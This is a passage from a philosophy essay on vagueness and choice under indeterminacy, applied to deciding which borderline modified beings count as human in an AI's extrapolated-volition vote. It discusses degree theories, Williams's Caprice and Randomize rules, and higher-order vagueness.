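The proof of this depends on what the language contains. Williams notes that a sentence with a fixed degree of 0.5 would follow from every sentence and entail every sentence. Programmers might well add such a sentence to stand for "undecided", and if they did, the AI could no longer safely chain valid arguments together.

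Williams's main objection to Smith concerns belief. Smith thinks that a person's degree of belief in a statement should be the degree of truth they expect it to have. Someone who knows that Mara is exactly half human should therefore be 0.5 confident that she is human and not human, and only 0.5 confident that she is human or not human. But Smith's logic classes the first as a contradiction and the second as a logical truth, and we normally think we should reject contradictions and accept logical truths. So Smith keeps classical logic but loses its usual role in guiding belief. Williams prefers degrees based on precisifications, like those of Iacona and Iaquinto.

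I think the choice between the systems depends on the kind of instructions builders write. An AI that has to follow several connected clauses about humans needs to account for the links between borderline cases, which verities do and the Łukasiewicz rules don't.

### A degree is not yet a decision

Suppose the five groups are human to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI still has to choose between X and Y, and it could use the degrees to make that choice in several ways.

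| Rule | What someone in group 3 gets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone above 0.5 | No vote | X wins by 521 to 519 |
| Weight each vote by its owner's degree | 0.4 of a vote | Y wins by 531 to 521 |
| Take whichever result is truer | Nothing directly | X, since "the base chooses X" has degree 0.6 |
| Draw one boundary at random | A 40% chance of a full vote | X with a chance of 60% |

Counting everyone above 0.5 has a natural reading, since it admits whoever is more human than not, but the winner depends on where the threshold is set. At 0.4 or above, group 3 stays out and X wins, and at anything lower Y wins. In the row of 100 steps, Mara would have a vote at stage 49 and lose it at stage 50, although they differ by only 0.01. Builders who turned to degrees because tiny differences shouldn't matter so much would have put the sharp line back. Smith's grades don't justify the threshold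 either. They concern when a sentence is fit to reason from, and a sentence calling someone human could fail that test without justifying that person's exclusion.

Weighting votes gives a tally of 531, the same as the expected tally under epistemicism. An epistemicist takes 531 to be an average over possible tallies and the real tally to be a different number, while a degree theorist takes 531 to be the real tally. On the degree theorist's view, the builders have not taken a risk, because there is no true base they could fail to match.

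The choice of rule also affects Z, which the AI does only with two-thirds support. If all the modified people oppose Z, it gets 700 of 1,040 votes (67.3%) under the threshold rule, and the AI goes ahead. With weighted votes, Z gets 700 of 1,052 (66.5%), and the AI refrains.

Drawing a boundary at random fits an alternative that Williams points out, which keeps Smith's numbers but changes their role. Smith would have an ideal judge hold a steady belief of 0.4 in a statement that is true to degree 0.4. On the alternative, the judge might be disposed to accept the statement 40% of the time and reject it the rest of the time. The AI would have to make a single draw for everybody. If it drew separately for each person, it would admit Ana and exclude Bea 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), even though they are duplicates.

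### From 0.4 human to 0.4 of a vote

The weighted tally needs an argument, which might go like this:

1. A being has a claim to a vote if and only if it is human.
2. Mara is human to degree 0.4.
3. So "Mara has a claim to a vote" is true to degree 0.4.
4. So Mara has a claim to 0.4 of a vote.

The theory supports the move to step 3, because on the Łukasiewicz rules an "if and only if" statement is completely true only when both sides are true to the same degree. It doesn't support the move to step 4, which turns a partly true claim to a whole vote into a completely true claim to part of one. That move is sometimes sensible. If a will leaves £1,000 to each of the dead man's old friends, an executor might give £400 to someone who was an old friend to degree 0.4. But if lifeguards have to rescue every human, they can't do their duty by rescuing Mara four-tenths of the way.

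Smith's closeness requirement offers some support for weights if we extend it from truth to treatment and say that very similar beings should get very similar votes. The extended requirement rules out a threshold but allows many kinds of weight. If the AI squared the degrees, for example, the weights would be 0.81, 0.64, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04. These also fall gradually, and Y would have 513.8 votes and lose.

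Proportional weights have the advantage that uncertainty about a group's degree of humanity doesn't change its expected weight, as long as the expected degree stays the same. Suppose the builders think group 3 is equally likely to be human to degree 0.2 or 0.6. With proportional weights, each person in the group has an expected weight of 0.4, the same as if the builders were sure that the degree was 0.4. With squared weights, the expected weight would be 0.2 instead of 0.16, so group 3 would get extra votes because the builders were unsure. Anyone who agrees with Smith that degree of belief is expected truth will want to avoid this, since he aims to use one number for both doubt due to ignorance and doubt due to vagueness.

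The main argument against proportional weights is that the reasons for giving someone a vote don't weaken in proportion to their degree of humanity. Arbital's reasons for including people, such as their ability to object, may apply fully to Mara when she is human to degree 0.4. If these are the reasons that matter, she should have a full vote, and voting weight shouldn't be based on degree of humanity.

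Numbers still matter. With 2,000 people in group 5, Y would win easily, as it did when the builders counted expected votes. In that case, a small chance of being human seemed to have too much influence on the result. A degree theorist can say that no chance is involved, because each of the 2,000 is certainly a little human. The question then is whether five beings who are each one-fifth human should together have as much say as one person.

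Weights are also hard to apply to anything except votes. Cederborg's filter protects members from hostile wishes. If group 3 had 0.4 of this protection, the AI might count a wish to reverse their modifications by force at 0.6 of its strength. Someone who accepts giving Mara 0.4 of a vote could easily reject that, and would then need a different rule for protection.

Machina says that the exact degrees usually don't matter for logic, only which statements are truer than others. But the exact degrees can change the result of a weighted vote. If they were 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the groups would be in the same order, but Y would have 519 votes and lose. So the builders need a scale on which 0.8 is twice as much as 0.4, and the logic doesn't provide one.

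### When descent and body disagree

For words whose criteria conflict, Machina lets each set of criteria assign its own degree and then takes a weighted average. The 50 uploaded people are human by descent but not by body, and the 50 synthetic people are the reverse. If descent has weight *w* and body has weight 1 − *w*, an uploaded person is human to degree *w* and a synthetic person to degree 1 − *w*. Y then has 479 + 50*w* votes and X has 521 + 50(1 − *w*), so Y wins only if *w* is greater than 0.92.

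This is more than supervaluationism could offer, since its readings conflicted. Anyone who thinks that descent matters less than eleven times as much as body can choose X without settling the exact weight. But Machina requires only that the average lie somewhere between the degrees that the separate criteria assign, which for these people means anywhere from 0 to 1. He also assigns a degree of 0.5 to cases that the criteria don't cover. That value is convenient for a logic, but it would give half a vote to any being that users of the word had never thought about.

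Zadeh mentioned truth degrees that are only partly ordered, so that neither of two cases has to rank above the other. An uploaded person could have one degree for descent and another for body, and would be neither more nor less human than a synthetic person. This describes the situation well, but the AI can't add such pairs to a tally until someone turns each pair into a single number.

### Other numbers between 0 and 1

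Several other things can look like a degree of truth when they appear as 0.4 in a database.

A **credence** is a degree of belief. For example, the builders might know that a sealed room contains either an unmodified person or a teapot, and have a credence of 0.4 that it is the person. Opening the door would settle the question, but nothing they could learn would settle whether someone they know to be human to degree 0.4 is human. Keefe (2017), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, examines Smith's proposal that one framework can cover both kinds of case. Iacona and Iaquinto instead distinguish verity from "credibility", the degree to which it is rational to accept a statement. Both follow the same mathematical rules, but a highly credible statement can be completely false.

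A **typicality rating** measures how good an example of its kind something is. A penguin is a poor example of a bird but is completely a bird, and a person with six fingers on each hand is completely human. The psychologist Hampton agrees that typicality and membership are different, but thinks that people judge both by how closely a thing resembles the category's prototype. If so, their ratings of modified people may partly reflect how unusual those people look.

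A **classifier's score** comes from software trained on examples that people have labeled. A score of 0.4 for "human" is usually an estimate of how likely it is that the label applies, given those examples. A blurred photograph of an unmodified man and a clear photograph of Mara could both get 0.4. Developers could also raise or lower Mara's score by changing the mix of examples, even if neither Mara nor the meaning of "human" had changed.

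### How people judge borderline cases

Machina suggests that degrees could come partly from research. Investigators would find out when people begin to feel unsure whether a man is bald, taking account of his age and the color and spread of his hair, and would fit degrees to the pattern. He thinks the resulting degrees would resemble a scientific hypothesis, neither fixed by the data nor wholly arbitrary.

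Psychologists have tried to measure such judgments. In an experiment Gregg Oden published in 1977, people rated how true a statement was by sticking a pin in a cork-topped board 200 millimeters long, with "absolutely false" at the left end and "absolutely true" at the right. A pin at 80 millimeters would mean 0.4. But people had to choose a point on a line, so they would have chosen one whether or not they thought of truth that way.

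Researchers can also ask for a yes or no and count the answers. If 40% of people say that Mara is human, each of them may be quite certain, in which case the figure measures disagreement. Under Hampton's Threshold Model, people put a thing in a category when its resemblance to the prototype passes a certain level. The share of yes answers could then decline smoothly as resemblance falls, even if every individual drew a sharp line. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports evidence from Diana Raffman that a minority of fluent speakers do draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. Other studies have found that people persistently disagree about borderline cases and answer inconsistently.

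Experiments on borderline contradictions give Machina some support in the dispute over "and". David Ripley asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that a circle "is near the square and it isn't near the square". Many agreed at least partly when the distance was neither short nor long, and Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier got similar results when they asked whether such sentences were true. This counts against the claim that everyone hears borderline contradictions as plainly false. But people may have meant that the circle was near in one sense and not in another, which is the reading Machina rules out. It is also easier to agree that one circle is and isn't near a square than that, of two circles at exactly the same distance, one is near and the other is not.

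Even clean data would leave the builders with a choice. People may know what "human" means without having to give any particular answer in unclear cases. If so, their answers in those cases would reflect their mood, the wording of the question or their feelings about modified people as much as the meaning of the word. A survey in a society that disliked modified people would produce low numbers for Mara, and an AI that used those numbers as voting weights would give the least say to the people the majority already wanted to exclude.

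## Choosing when nothing settles who is human

Suppose the builders conclude that no survey measures how human Mara is, and that nothing else settles whether she belongs in the extrapolation base. They still have to choose between X and Y. The usual theory of rational choice covers how to act when a fact is unknown, but here there may be no fact to know.

### Not knowing, and nothing to know

*Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) gives two versions of a story about a promise. A man at a party talks to a candidate about voting for her, and later finds that her rival has much better policies. In one version he can't remember whether he promised. In the other he remembers every word, but the words were ambiguous, and he was drunk enough that it was unclear whether he could promise anything. Asking the other guests could help the man who forgot, but not the man who remembers, because he already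 has all the facts and they don't settle whether he promised. Wondering, collecting evidence or hoping for a particular answer makes sense only if there is an answer.

In standard decision theory, an option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. The forgetful man can use his confidence that he promised as the probability. The man who remembers could choose 0.5, but it would not be the probability of any unknown event, so he would need some other reason to multiply by it.

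The builders are like the man who remembers. They know what X would do to every person alive. They want to do what the base would choose, but it is unsettled whether the base would choose X. They can say how good each choice is if group 3 is human and how good it is if group 3 is not, but they have no probabilities for combining the two values.

Dougherty describes two ways in which there could be nothing to know. On a semantic account, such as the supervaluationist's, the world is perfectly precise and only our language is vague. On a metaphysical account, no fact in the world settles whether a borderline individual is human, and even an omniscient speaker of a perfectly precise language should acknowledge this. The difference matters to builders who hope to remove the doubt by choosing better words, but it matters less to how they should choose while the doubt remains. Williams's theory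 of such choices is neutral between the two accounts.

### Alpha and the broker

Williams borrows an imaginary machine, the Cabinet, from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha steps in, the machine disrupts his body and mind, and a person called Omega steps out. The dials are set so that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment that would cost him about $100 now and give Omega thousands. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself, and would otherwise spend the money on a last party.

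Williams gives Alpha's life up to the machine a value of −100. The years afterwards, if he has them, add 100, the riches add another 100, and the party adds 10.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega | Expected utility at even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 | −40 |

The last column applies to a different machine, which gives Alpha an even chance of surviving and otherwise replaces him with someone else. With that machine he should invest, because he would gain 90 if he survives and lose only 10 if he doesn't. The other figures are the same for the original machine, but Alpha has no probabilities for the two columns.

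To see what Alpha is disposed to do, we could offer the deal to many duplicates of him, or wipe his memory and ask again, and we could also vary the size of the prize. Williams describes four patterns:

- **Universal Acceptance**: Alpha always invests, however small the prize.
- **Universal Rejection**: Alpha always refuses, however large the prize.
- **Threshold**: Alpha invests whenever the prize is above a certain size and refuses whenever it is below.
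- **Inconstant**: Alpha sometimes invests and sometimes refuses, even when the prize is the same.

Williams argues for the inconstant pattern by eliminating the others. He assumes, against Derek Parfit, that what matters to Alpha is whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha would then be treating an unsettled question as settled if he always refused or always invested. In the first case he would ignore Omega's interests completely, as if Omega were someone else, and in the second he would act as if Omega were himself.

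The threshold pattern gives Omega's riches partial weight. An epistemicist can explain this as ordinary caution. With even chances of survival, for example, Alpha should invest whenever the prize is worth more than 20. A degree theorist can say that Omega is partly Alpha, so Alpha has a partial interest in Omega's money. Williams thinks these are the only good explanations. Someone who keeps classical logic but rejects hidden boundaries is therefore left with inconstancy.

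He doesn't regard this as a proof, and he thinks indeterminacy may call for different attitudes in different areas. For CEV, the corresponding assumption would be that being human is what gives someone a claim to a vote. Builders who think "human" was only a rough guide to who should have a vote can reject that assumption. They could then count every borderline being, or give them all reduced votes, without implying anything about who is human.

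### Caprice and Randomize

Williams starts with the supervaluationist's acceptable ways of making a vague matter precise, which he calls sharpenings. Each sharpening settles whether Alpha is Omega, and therefore how confident Alpha should be that he will survive and how much he should want Omega to be rich. Alpha therefore has a set of beliefs and desires for each sharpening, rather than a single set.

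Under Caprice, a rule Williams takes from Brian Weatherson, an act is permissible if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. But Caprice also allows him to refuse every time, or to follow a threshold, so it doesn't explain inconstancy. Williams therefore adds Randomize, under which Alpha should choose at random, giving each act a chance equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

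In the voting example, X is best on three of the six boundaries and Y on the other three. Caprice permits choosing either but not doing nothing, assuming that the members on each boundary would rather have their winner than neither. Randomize gives X a 50% chance if the boundaries count equally, and 60% with the unequal weights from the degree theories. With equal weights, splitting group 5 in two would cut X's chance to 43%, so using Randomize requires a reason for weighting the boundaries one way rather than another.

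Small improvements also matter less under these rules. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, takes this point from Ruth Chang's work on hard choices. A small bonus for one option should settle an exact tie, but it doesn't settle a really hard choice. Suppose a small change to X wins over six clear members, so that they split 527 to 473. With the credences used earlier, Y's expected tally falls from 531 to 525, and builders who count expected votes switch from Y to X. But X still wins on the three narrowest boundaries and loses on the others, so both remain permissible under Caprice.

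Neither rule allows hedging. Williams imagines a patient on the border between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive, no treatment is best if the patient is dead, and a cheap, mediocre treatment is never best. A doctor who merely didn't know whether the patient was alive might sensibly choose the cheap treatment, but Williams's rules forbid that choice if nothing settles whether the patient is alive.

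For CEV this depends on how each run combines people's wishes. Suppose there is a compromise, W, that everyone considers nine-tenths as good as their favorite. If the AI counts only first choices, W gets no votes wherever the boundary is drawn, so the rules forbid it. If the AI adds up how much everyone likes each option, W wins easily on every boundary. So the rules can allow a compromise between people's wishes, even though they forbid one between boundaries.

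### Choices that have to fit together

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to cancel the contract and return half the money. The refund would pay for a mediocre party worth 5.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the contract | +100 | −100 |
| Cancel it | +5 | −95 |
| Never having invested | +10 | −90 |

Cancelling is best if Alpha is not Omega, so Caprice seems to permit it. But if he invests and then cancels, he ends up 5 worse off than if he had refused at the start, whether or not he is Omega. If he makes each choice by tossing a fair coin, he will invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

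Williams concludes that the whole course of action has to be best on some sharpening. Investing and keeping the contract passes this test, but investing and cancelling doesn't. Nobody can plan for every choice they will face, so Williams suggests keeping a score. Alpha starts with all the sharpenings, and after each act he crosses out those on which it wasn't best. His next act must be best on one of the remaining sharpenings, and if he randomizes, he does so only over those. After he invests, only sharpenings on which he is Omega remain, so he keeps the contract.

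An AI that kept such a score might settle other questions by choosing between X and Y. If the AI needs two-thirds support to act, it does Z on the three narrowest boundaries and refrains on the three widest. Choosing X crosses out the three widest boundaries, so the AI must then do Z, whereas choosing Y means it must refrain, even if X and Y have nothing to do with Z.

The contract example gives little support to this result. An AI that chose X but refrained from Z would go against the base's wishes exactly once, whichever boundary we apply. An AI that chose X and did Z would go against them either twice or not at all. Neither course is worse than the other on every boundary, whereas in the contract example, investing and then cancelling is worse than refusing on every sharpening. A cautious builder might prefer one certain mistake to the risk of two. Williams's rule forbids that choice because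 it is a hedge, so builders who reject his ban on hedging have no reason to accept the rule here.

### Elga's objection

The philosopher Adam Elga asked what happens if the broker offers Alpha a few extra dollars, worth 1, to decide in five minutes. Alpha would lose nothing by waiting, so he should take the money. But he knows that he will then choose at random, with an even chance of investing. The value of waiting seems to be:

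- if he is Omega, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 + 1 = 56, which is less than the 100 he gets by investing now
- if he is not Omega, 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × (−90) + 1 = −94, which is less than the −90 he gets by refusing now

Waiting isn't best on either sharpening, so Caprice forbids it. Yet the best complete plans are to wait and then invest (+101 if he is Omega) and to wait and then refuse (−89 if he is not), so every plan that Caprice permits begins with a step that it forbids.

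Williams offers two ways out that he considers stable, one of which he calls incremental hyperplanning. Each sharpening comes with a complete plan, and Alpha may take any step that belongs to a plan he hasn't yet ruled out. All the best plans begin with waiting, so Alpha waits. His views about whether he will survive never change, and the score is only a record that keeps his acts consistent. The drawback is that we can no longer explain his step in the ordinary way, by his current beliefs, desires and options.

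The other is mind-making, which Williams finds attractive but controversial. When Alpha chooses to invest, he also comes to believe that he is Omega, although he knows he has no grounds for believing it. Before he chooses, he assumes he will act rationally later. On a sharpening where he is Omega, the rational act is to invest, so he can be certain he will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On a sharpening where he is not Omega, he can be certain he will refuse, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is then the best option on both. But on each sharpening he has to be certain of something he knows has only an even chance.

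The record-keeping version seems safer for an AI. It could act on the boundary after group 2 and still tell people truthfully that nothing settles whether group 3 is human. An AI that made up its mind would report that group 3 is not human, and people might mistake this for a discovery.

Both versions distinguish choosing at random from choosing to flip a coin. Suppose the broker pays Alpha the same bonus to let a coin decide. Flipping the coin is worth 56 or −94, as waiting seemed to be, but no later choice could raise these figures. Flipping is therefore impermissible, even though it gives the same chances of the same outcomes as waiting and choosing at random. It also leaves Alpha's score unchanged, so if the coin makes him invest, nothing then stops him from cancelling at a loss.

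### Moss: a new choice each time

Sarah Moss rejects the demand for consistency in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015). She holds that whether an act is rational depends only on the person's state of mind at the time. If Alpha now sides with the view that he is not Omega, he may cancel the contract, and his earlier investment doesn't count against doing so.

Moss's view fits how people deal with some hard choices. Someone who turns down a job abroad in spring and accepts a slightly worse one in autumn may have changed their mind, and we wouldn't normally call them irrational. On this view, we also don't have to explain why an arbitrary choice should bind anyone. Williams answers that people who don't bind themselves can end up worse off whatever the facts. But Moss's view allows an agent who already sees this danger to take it into account at each choice, as one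 of their present concerns.

The danger is greater for an AI whose choices other people can prompt. Suppose the AI chooses between X and Y with even chances each time someone asks, and can go from X to Y but not back. People who want Y can just keep asking. After five requests, there is a 31 in 32 chance that the AI has chosen Y. An AI that followed Williams's rule would stick with its first answer. Builders who agree with Moss would have to give the AI a separate reason to do so, such as to avoid rewarding persistence.

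### Asking about each being in turn

The AI might decide about one person at a time instead of choosing a boundary. Williams tests Randomize on a case like this, the forced march, where someone must say yes or no about each member of a sorites series in order. His series has 99 borderline color patches between red and orange, and so 100 possible cut-offs. Mara's row has the same numbers, since its stages 1 to 99 are borderline. Suppose a different person has stopped at each of these stages, and the AI registers them for the base one at a time, beginning with the least modified.

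1. The person at stage 1 is human on 99 of the 100 cut-offs, so the AI says yes with a chance of 99/100.
2. If it says yes, it crosses out the cut-off before stage 1. The person at stage 2 is human on 98 of the remaining 99.
3. After ninety yeses, ten cut-offs remain, and the person at stage 91 is human on nine of them. The chance of another yes is 9/10.
4. If the AI goes on saying yes, the chance falls to 3/4 at stage 97, 2/3 at stage 98 and 1/2 at stage 99.

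This is a good model of the pressure people feel in a forced march. Having just said yes to one person, the AI will probably say yes to the next, even if it would have said no had it met that person first. The person at stage 91 has a 9% chance of a yes if the AI considers them first, but a 90% chance after ninety yeses. The AI probably won't get that far, since the chance of ninety yeses in a row is only 10%.

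If the AI begins with the most modified person, its earlier answers push it toward saying no instead. After saying no down to stage 4, it has a 3/4 chance of saying no at stage 3, where it would almost certainly have said yes if it had begun there. But each person's overall chance of being included is the same whichever end the AI begins from. The person at stage 50, for example, is included half the time. The AI could therefore draw one cut-off before it met anyone, and the interviews would not affect who is included.

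People don't quite follow Williams's rule. He notes that someone who finally says "not red" will often go back and say the same of the last few patches. If an AI learned this habit from people, its list would depend on the order of the interviews, and it could later remove someone it had included.

Randomize would also explain why the sorites argument is persuasive. If someone asks whether the line falls between stages 50 and 51, the answer is no on 99 of the 100 cut-offs, so a speaker will nearly always deny it. The same is true of any other adjacent pair. But the claim that the line falls between no pair is false on every cut-off, so nobody who follows the rule will accept it. An epistemicist would instead say that, for all we know, the line falls between stages 50 and 51.

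### Other ways to decide what one ought to do

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams extends the problem from Alpha's self-interest to moral choices, and compares three kinds of theory.

One kind of view treats indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty, so the builders can use their credences. Epistemicism is the best-known example, but Williams thinks it doesn't suit words like "permissible", whose boundary doesn't seem to move with usage. If we met a society that called different acts permissible, we would think it disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that it was talking about something else. This objection is weaker for "human" in the biological sense, whose boundary might easily have been slightly different. Williams prefers a view that Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron apply to the future. On this view, it may be indeterminate whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow, yet it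 is reasonable to be unsure whether they will.

Even if vagueness is a kind of uncertainty, it could be uncertainty about facts or about values. Williams thinks people deciding what to do should average over possible facts but ignore their doubts about which values are correct. On his view, builders who aren't sure whether Mara is human may average over the two possibilities only if their doubt counts as doubt about a fact. He leans toward thinking it does, but knows of no decisive argument.

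The second kind of theory changes the ordinary rules of truth. Some of these theories say that borderline statements are neither true nor false, and others that they are both. On either view, when it is indeterminate what someone ought to do, the most workable advice is that they may do anything not clearly ruled out. Williams objects with an example about a bower bird, which likes blue things. Someone who has promised it something blue has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. The advice allows either gift, but obviously the bird should get the spoon. Degree theorists can explain this because they can choose the act that it is most true to call permissible, so Williams rates their theory highest of this kind. But he warns that the corresponding rule for uncertainty, which is to choose the act most likely to be right, goes wrong when one possible mistake is much worse than another. The builders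 faced this problem earlier, when X was more likely to win but Y won by more.

The third kind is his own mind-making theory, on which an act is permissible if it is not determinately wrong. Someone who acts on this basis cannot be criticized from a neutral position. Anyone who condemns the builders for choosing X must hold that group 3 is human, and so takes sides on a question that nothing settles.

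This theory seems to allow the fork too. Williams answers that someone who gives the bird the fork may turn out to have judged well, but unreliably, since they could easily have judged the other way. He compares them to an unreliable coffee machine that sometimes makes great coffee. A good person will therefore choose the clearly permissible option when there is one. This also explains why people remain uneasy after an arbitrary choice, even if they believe it was permissible.

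### One choice, for everyone, for good

An arbitrary choice between X and Y is harder to accept than one in Alpha's case. Alpha mostly risks his own money, whereas the builders would decide for everyone, including the people whose membership is in doubt. It matters little here that neutral people couldn't criticize the choice, because the people in group 3 aren't neutral and have no reason to be. If the AI faced many such choices, a group that lost one might win the next, but a single irreversible choice gives the losers no second chance.

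Caprice alone is too permissive here. A builder who dislikes modified people could choose X for that reason, and the rule would permit it because X is best on some boundary. The alternatives below all restrict the builders' discretion.

#### Choosing at random

Randomizing keeps the builders' prejudices out of the final choice, although they could still enter through the weights. It also gives the modified people some chance of getting their way. But if the AI chooses Y, nobody can defend that choice on its merits to the supporters of X, because a random number decided it.

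They would at least want to check that the number was random, which suggests a public lottery. But holding a public lottery means choosing to flip a coin, which Williams's theory forbids unless the lottery has some value of its own. In Alpha's case, flipping a coin is worth 55 or −95 if the procedure itself has no value. If a fair and visible procedure were worth more than 5 to him, flipping would be the best option if he is not Omega. If the procedure were worth more than 45, flipping would be best either way. Builders can defend a lottery in the same way if people care enough about how the AI makes its choice.

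#### Waiting

CEV already allows the AI to leave some matters pending. Alpha lost nothing by waiting, because the broker's offer stayed the same and the bonus went to him. But while the AI waits, the world changes, and people who would have benefited from either X or Y go without.

Waiting also won't reveal who is human, since there is nothing to reveal, but it could still help. If thirty of the clear members who want Y switched to X, X would lead by 551 to 449, a margin of 102, and the 100 modified people could no longer change the result. Waiting can also make things worse. If more people modified themselves in the meantime, and 400 or more borderline people opposed Z, they could cancel its margin and make that choice depend on the boundary too.

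#### Including every borderline being

The builders could count everyone who isn't clearly non-human, in which case Y wins by 58. Williams mentions a principle called moral safety that might support this. On this principle, if it is wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. Extended to indeterminacy, it implies that if it is wrong to leave out a human, it is also wrong to leave out anyone whose humanity is indeterminate.

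The principle works best when including someone takes little from other people. Protecting group 3 from forced changes to their bodies takes nothing from the clear members except the power to force those changes. But each extra vote reduces everyone else's influence. The 521 clear members who want X could say that it is also wrong to let non-humans outvote humans, and moral safety would then forbid both including and excluding group 3. Over-inclusion would also give programs that copy themselves even more power than counting expected votes did, because each copy would have a full vote.

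Builders could therefore use a wide boundary for protection and a narrower one for votes. They would need two clauses, one giving votes to humans and another protecting everyone who isn't clearly non-human, so that the AI didn't have to read "human" in two ways. They would still have to draw the line for votes.

#### Acting only where all boundaries agree

The supervaluationist's rule of acting only where the runs agree resembles Williams's advice to choose the clearly permissible option, but that advice helps only when such an option exists.

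Two cases in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* show the difference between a choice that can be declined and one that can't. In both, nothing settles whether Alpha is Omega. In the first, a broker offers Alpha a holiday now in return for hard labor by Omega later. If Alpha is Omega, this is a fair bargain, and if not, it forces a stranger to work for Alpha's holiday. Alpha can avoid the problem by refusing. In the second, Alpha gets the benefits regardless and must choose whether Omega or a third person, Beta, does the labor. Omega would have to work twice as hard as Beta for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, Alpha should choose Omega, who will at least have had the benefits. If not, Alpha should choose Beta, who would suffer less. Alpha has to pick one, though neither choice is clearly permissible.

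Whether the AI can decline to choose between X and Y depends on what the members think of having neither. If, wherever the boundary is drawn, most members would rather have either arrangement than the present state of the world, doing nothing certainly goes against the base, while choosing X or Y only might. If many members would be content to have neither, doing nothing is easier to defend.

An AI could act on only the parts of X and Y that are supported wherever the boundary of "human" is drawn. This works if those parts are worth having separately, but some arrangements are worth having only as a whole, and carrying out part of one might leave people with something nobody wanted.

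## When the edge of the borderline zone is itself vague

The voting example relies on a visible line between its 1,000 clear members and its 100 borderline beings. In a population with people at every point in Mara's row, the builders would find it as hard to pick out the first borderline person as the last human.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses twilight as an example of a borderline case, since it is neither clearly day nor clearly night. It is also unclear when twilight begins, so some moments are borderline cases of "borderline". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it makes "clear member" a vague term too. Mara is clearly human with a hearing implant. Once her genome lies well outside the normal range, some people will hesitate to call her clearly human and others won't.

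"Clearly human" therefore has its own sorites argument. If replacing one neuron can't turn a clearly human person into an unclear case, Mara is still clearly human when all her neurons are artificial. Calling the middle of the row "borderline" was supposed to stop this kind of reasoning, but Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, describes how the difficulty threatens to come back one level up.

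### "Definitely" and "definitely definitely"

Philosophers discuss this precisely by adding the word "definitely" to their logic, written as D. Mara is a borderline case when she is neither definitely human nor definitely not human. Fara's *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) lists several things "definitely" could mean, such as "one could say so without misleading anyone", "someone can know that" or "it is true that". For a supervaluationist, Mara is definitely human if she is human on every admissible boundary. If it is unsettled which boundaries are admissible, it can be unsettled whether she is definitely human, so "definitely definitely human" is a stronger claim than "definitely human".

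An invented model shows how much stronger. Take the row of 100 steps, with an unmodified Mara at stage 0, and suppose that anyone who draws the line at some stage should also accept a line up to ten stages earlier or later. No line may exclude the unmodified Mara. For someone who draws the line at stage 50:

- Mara is human up to stage 50.
- She is definitely human up to stage 40, since a line at 40 is acceptable.
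- She is definitely definitely human up to stage 30, since anyone who drew the line at 40 would have to accept one at 30.

Each further "definitely" removes another ten stages, and after five of them only stage 0 is left. Some cases should survive any number of repetitions. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara's argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, gives the example of a man with no hair, who is bald no matter how many times we add "definitely". He calls such cases absolutely definite, and the unmodified Mara seems to be one.

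But in this model the absolutely definite cases stop after stage 0, so a single step of modification separates them from all the others, which is hard to believe. Mark Sainsbury pressed this objection in his lecture *Concepts Without Boundaries* (1990). However many levels of borderline case a theorist adds, there will be a set of people who are human without any vagueness at all, and that set will have a sharp edge that nothing in our use of the word supports.

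### The same trouble in each theory

Supervaluationists wanted to avoid a sharp line between humans and non-humans, but Domosławski explains that they seem to have replaced it with two, one where beings stop counting as human on every admissible boundary and another where they start counting as non-human on every one. The obvious answer is that "admissible" is vague too. Epistemicists reply that if usage is fine-grained enough to pick out a collection of boundaries, it has already drawn a sharp line around that collection, and it is no harder to believe that usage picks out a single boundary. Sainsbury adds that a supervaluationist who relies on a vague notion of admissibility is no longer describing vague words in precise terms.

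Degree theorists have many more lines to defend. If group 3 is human to degree 0.4, it is not human to degree 0.41, though nothing in the way people talk distinguishes the two figures. There is also a line between being human to degree 1 and falling just short. Sainsbury remarks that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The encyclopedia suggests a defense by analogy. A polygon with enough straight sides is a good model of a circle even though no part of a circle is straight, and exact degrees might similarly be a useful model of "human" without being facts about it.

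That defense helps less if the AI weights votes by degree. If every degree could reasonably be 0.1 higher or lower, Y's total of 531 could be anything from 521 to 541, so at worst Y ties with X. If the degrees could be off by 0.15, the range is 516 to 545, and X wins under some reasonable assignments of degrees.

Epistemicists have the least trouble here. They can read "definitely" as "someone can know that", which makes higher-order vagueness ignorance about what we can know. Knowing that one knows something needs a second margin for error. If the ten stages in the model are that margin, people can know that Mara is human at stage 35, but can't know that they know it. This adds hidden lines, but someone who already accepts one has little reason to refuse others. The builders therefore can't be sure which people they should be certain are human.

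### Fara's argument

Many philosophers explain the lack of a sharp line between human and non-human in a sorites series by pointing to the borderline cases between them. If that is a good explanation, it should also apply to the line between the definitely human and everyone else, then to the line between the definitely definitely human and everyone else, and so on. Fara shows that these explanations can't all be correct if "definitely" means "it is true that".

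She puts the explanation in the form of gap principles. In a row where each person is slightly more modified than the one before, the principles are:

- **G1:** If someone is definitely human, the next person is not definitely non-human.
- **G2:** If someone is definitely definitely human, the next person is not definitely not definitely human.
- **G3:** If someone is definitely definitely definitely human, the next person is not definitely not definitely definitely human.

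The list continues with one more "definitely" each time. The argument also uses D-introduction, the rule that "definitely P" follows from any statement P. Supervaluationists who identify truth with supertruth seem committed to this rule, because a statement that is true on every boundary is definitely true.

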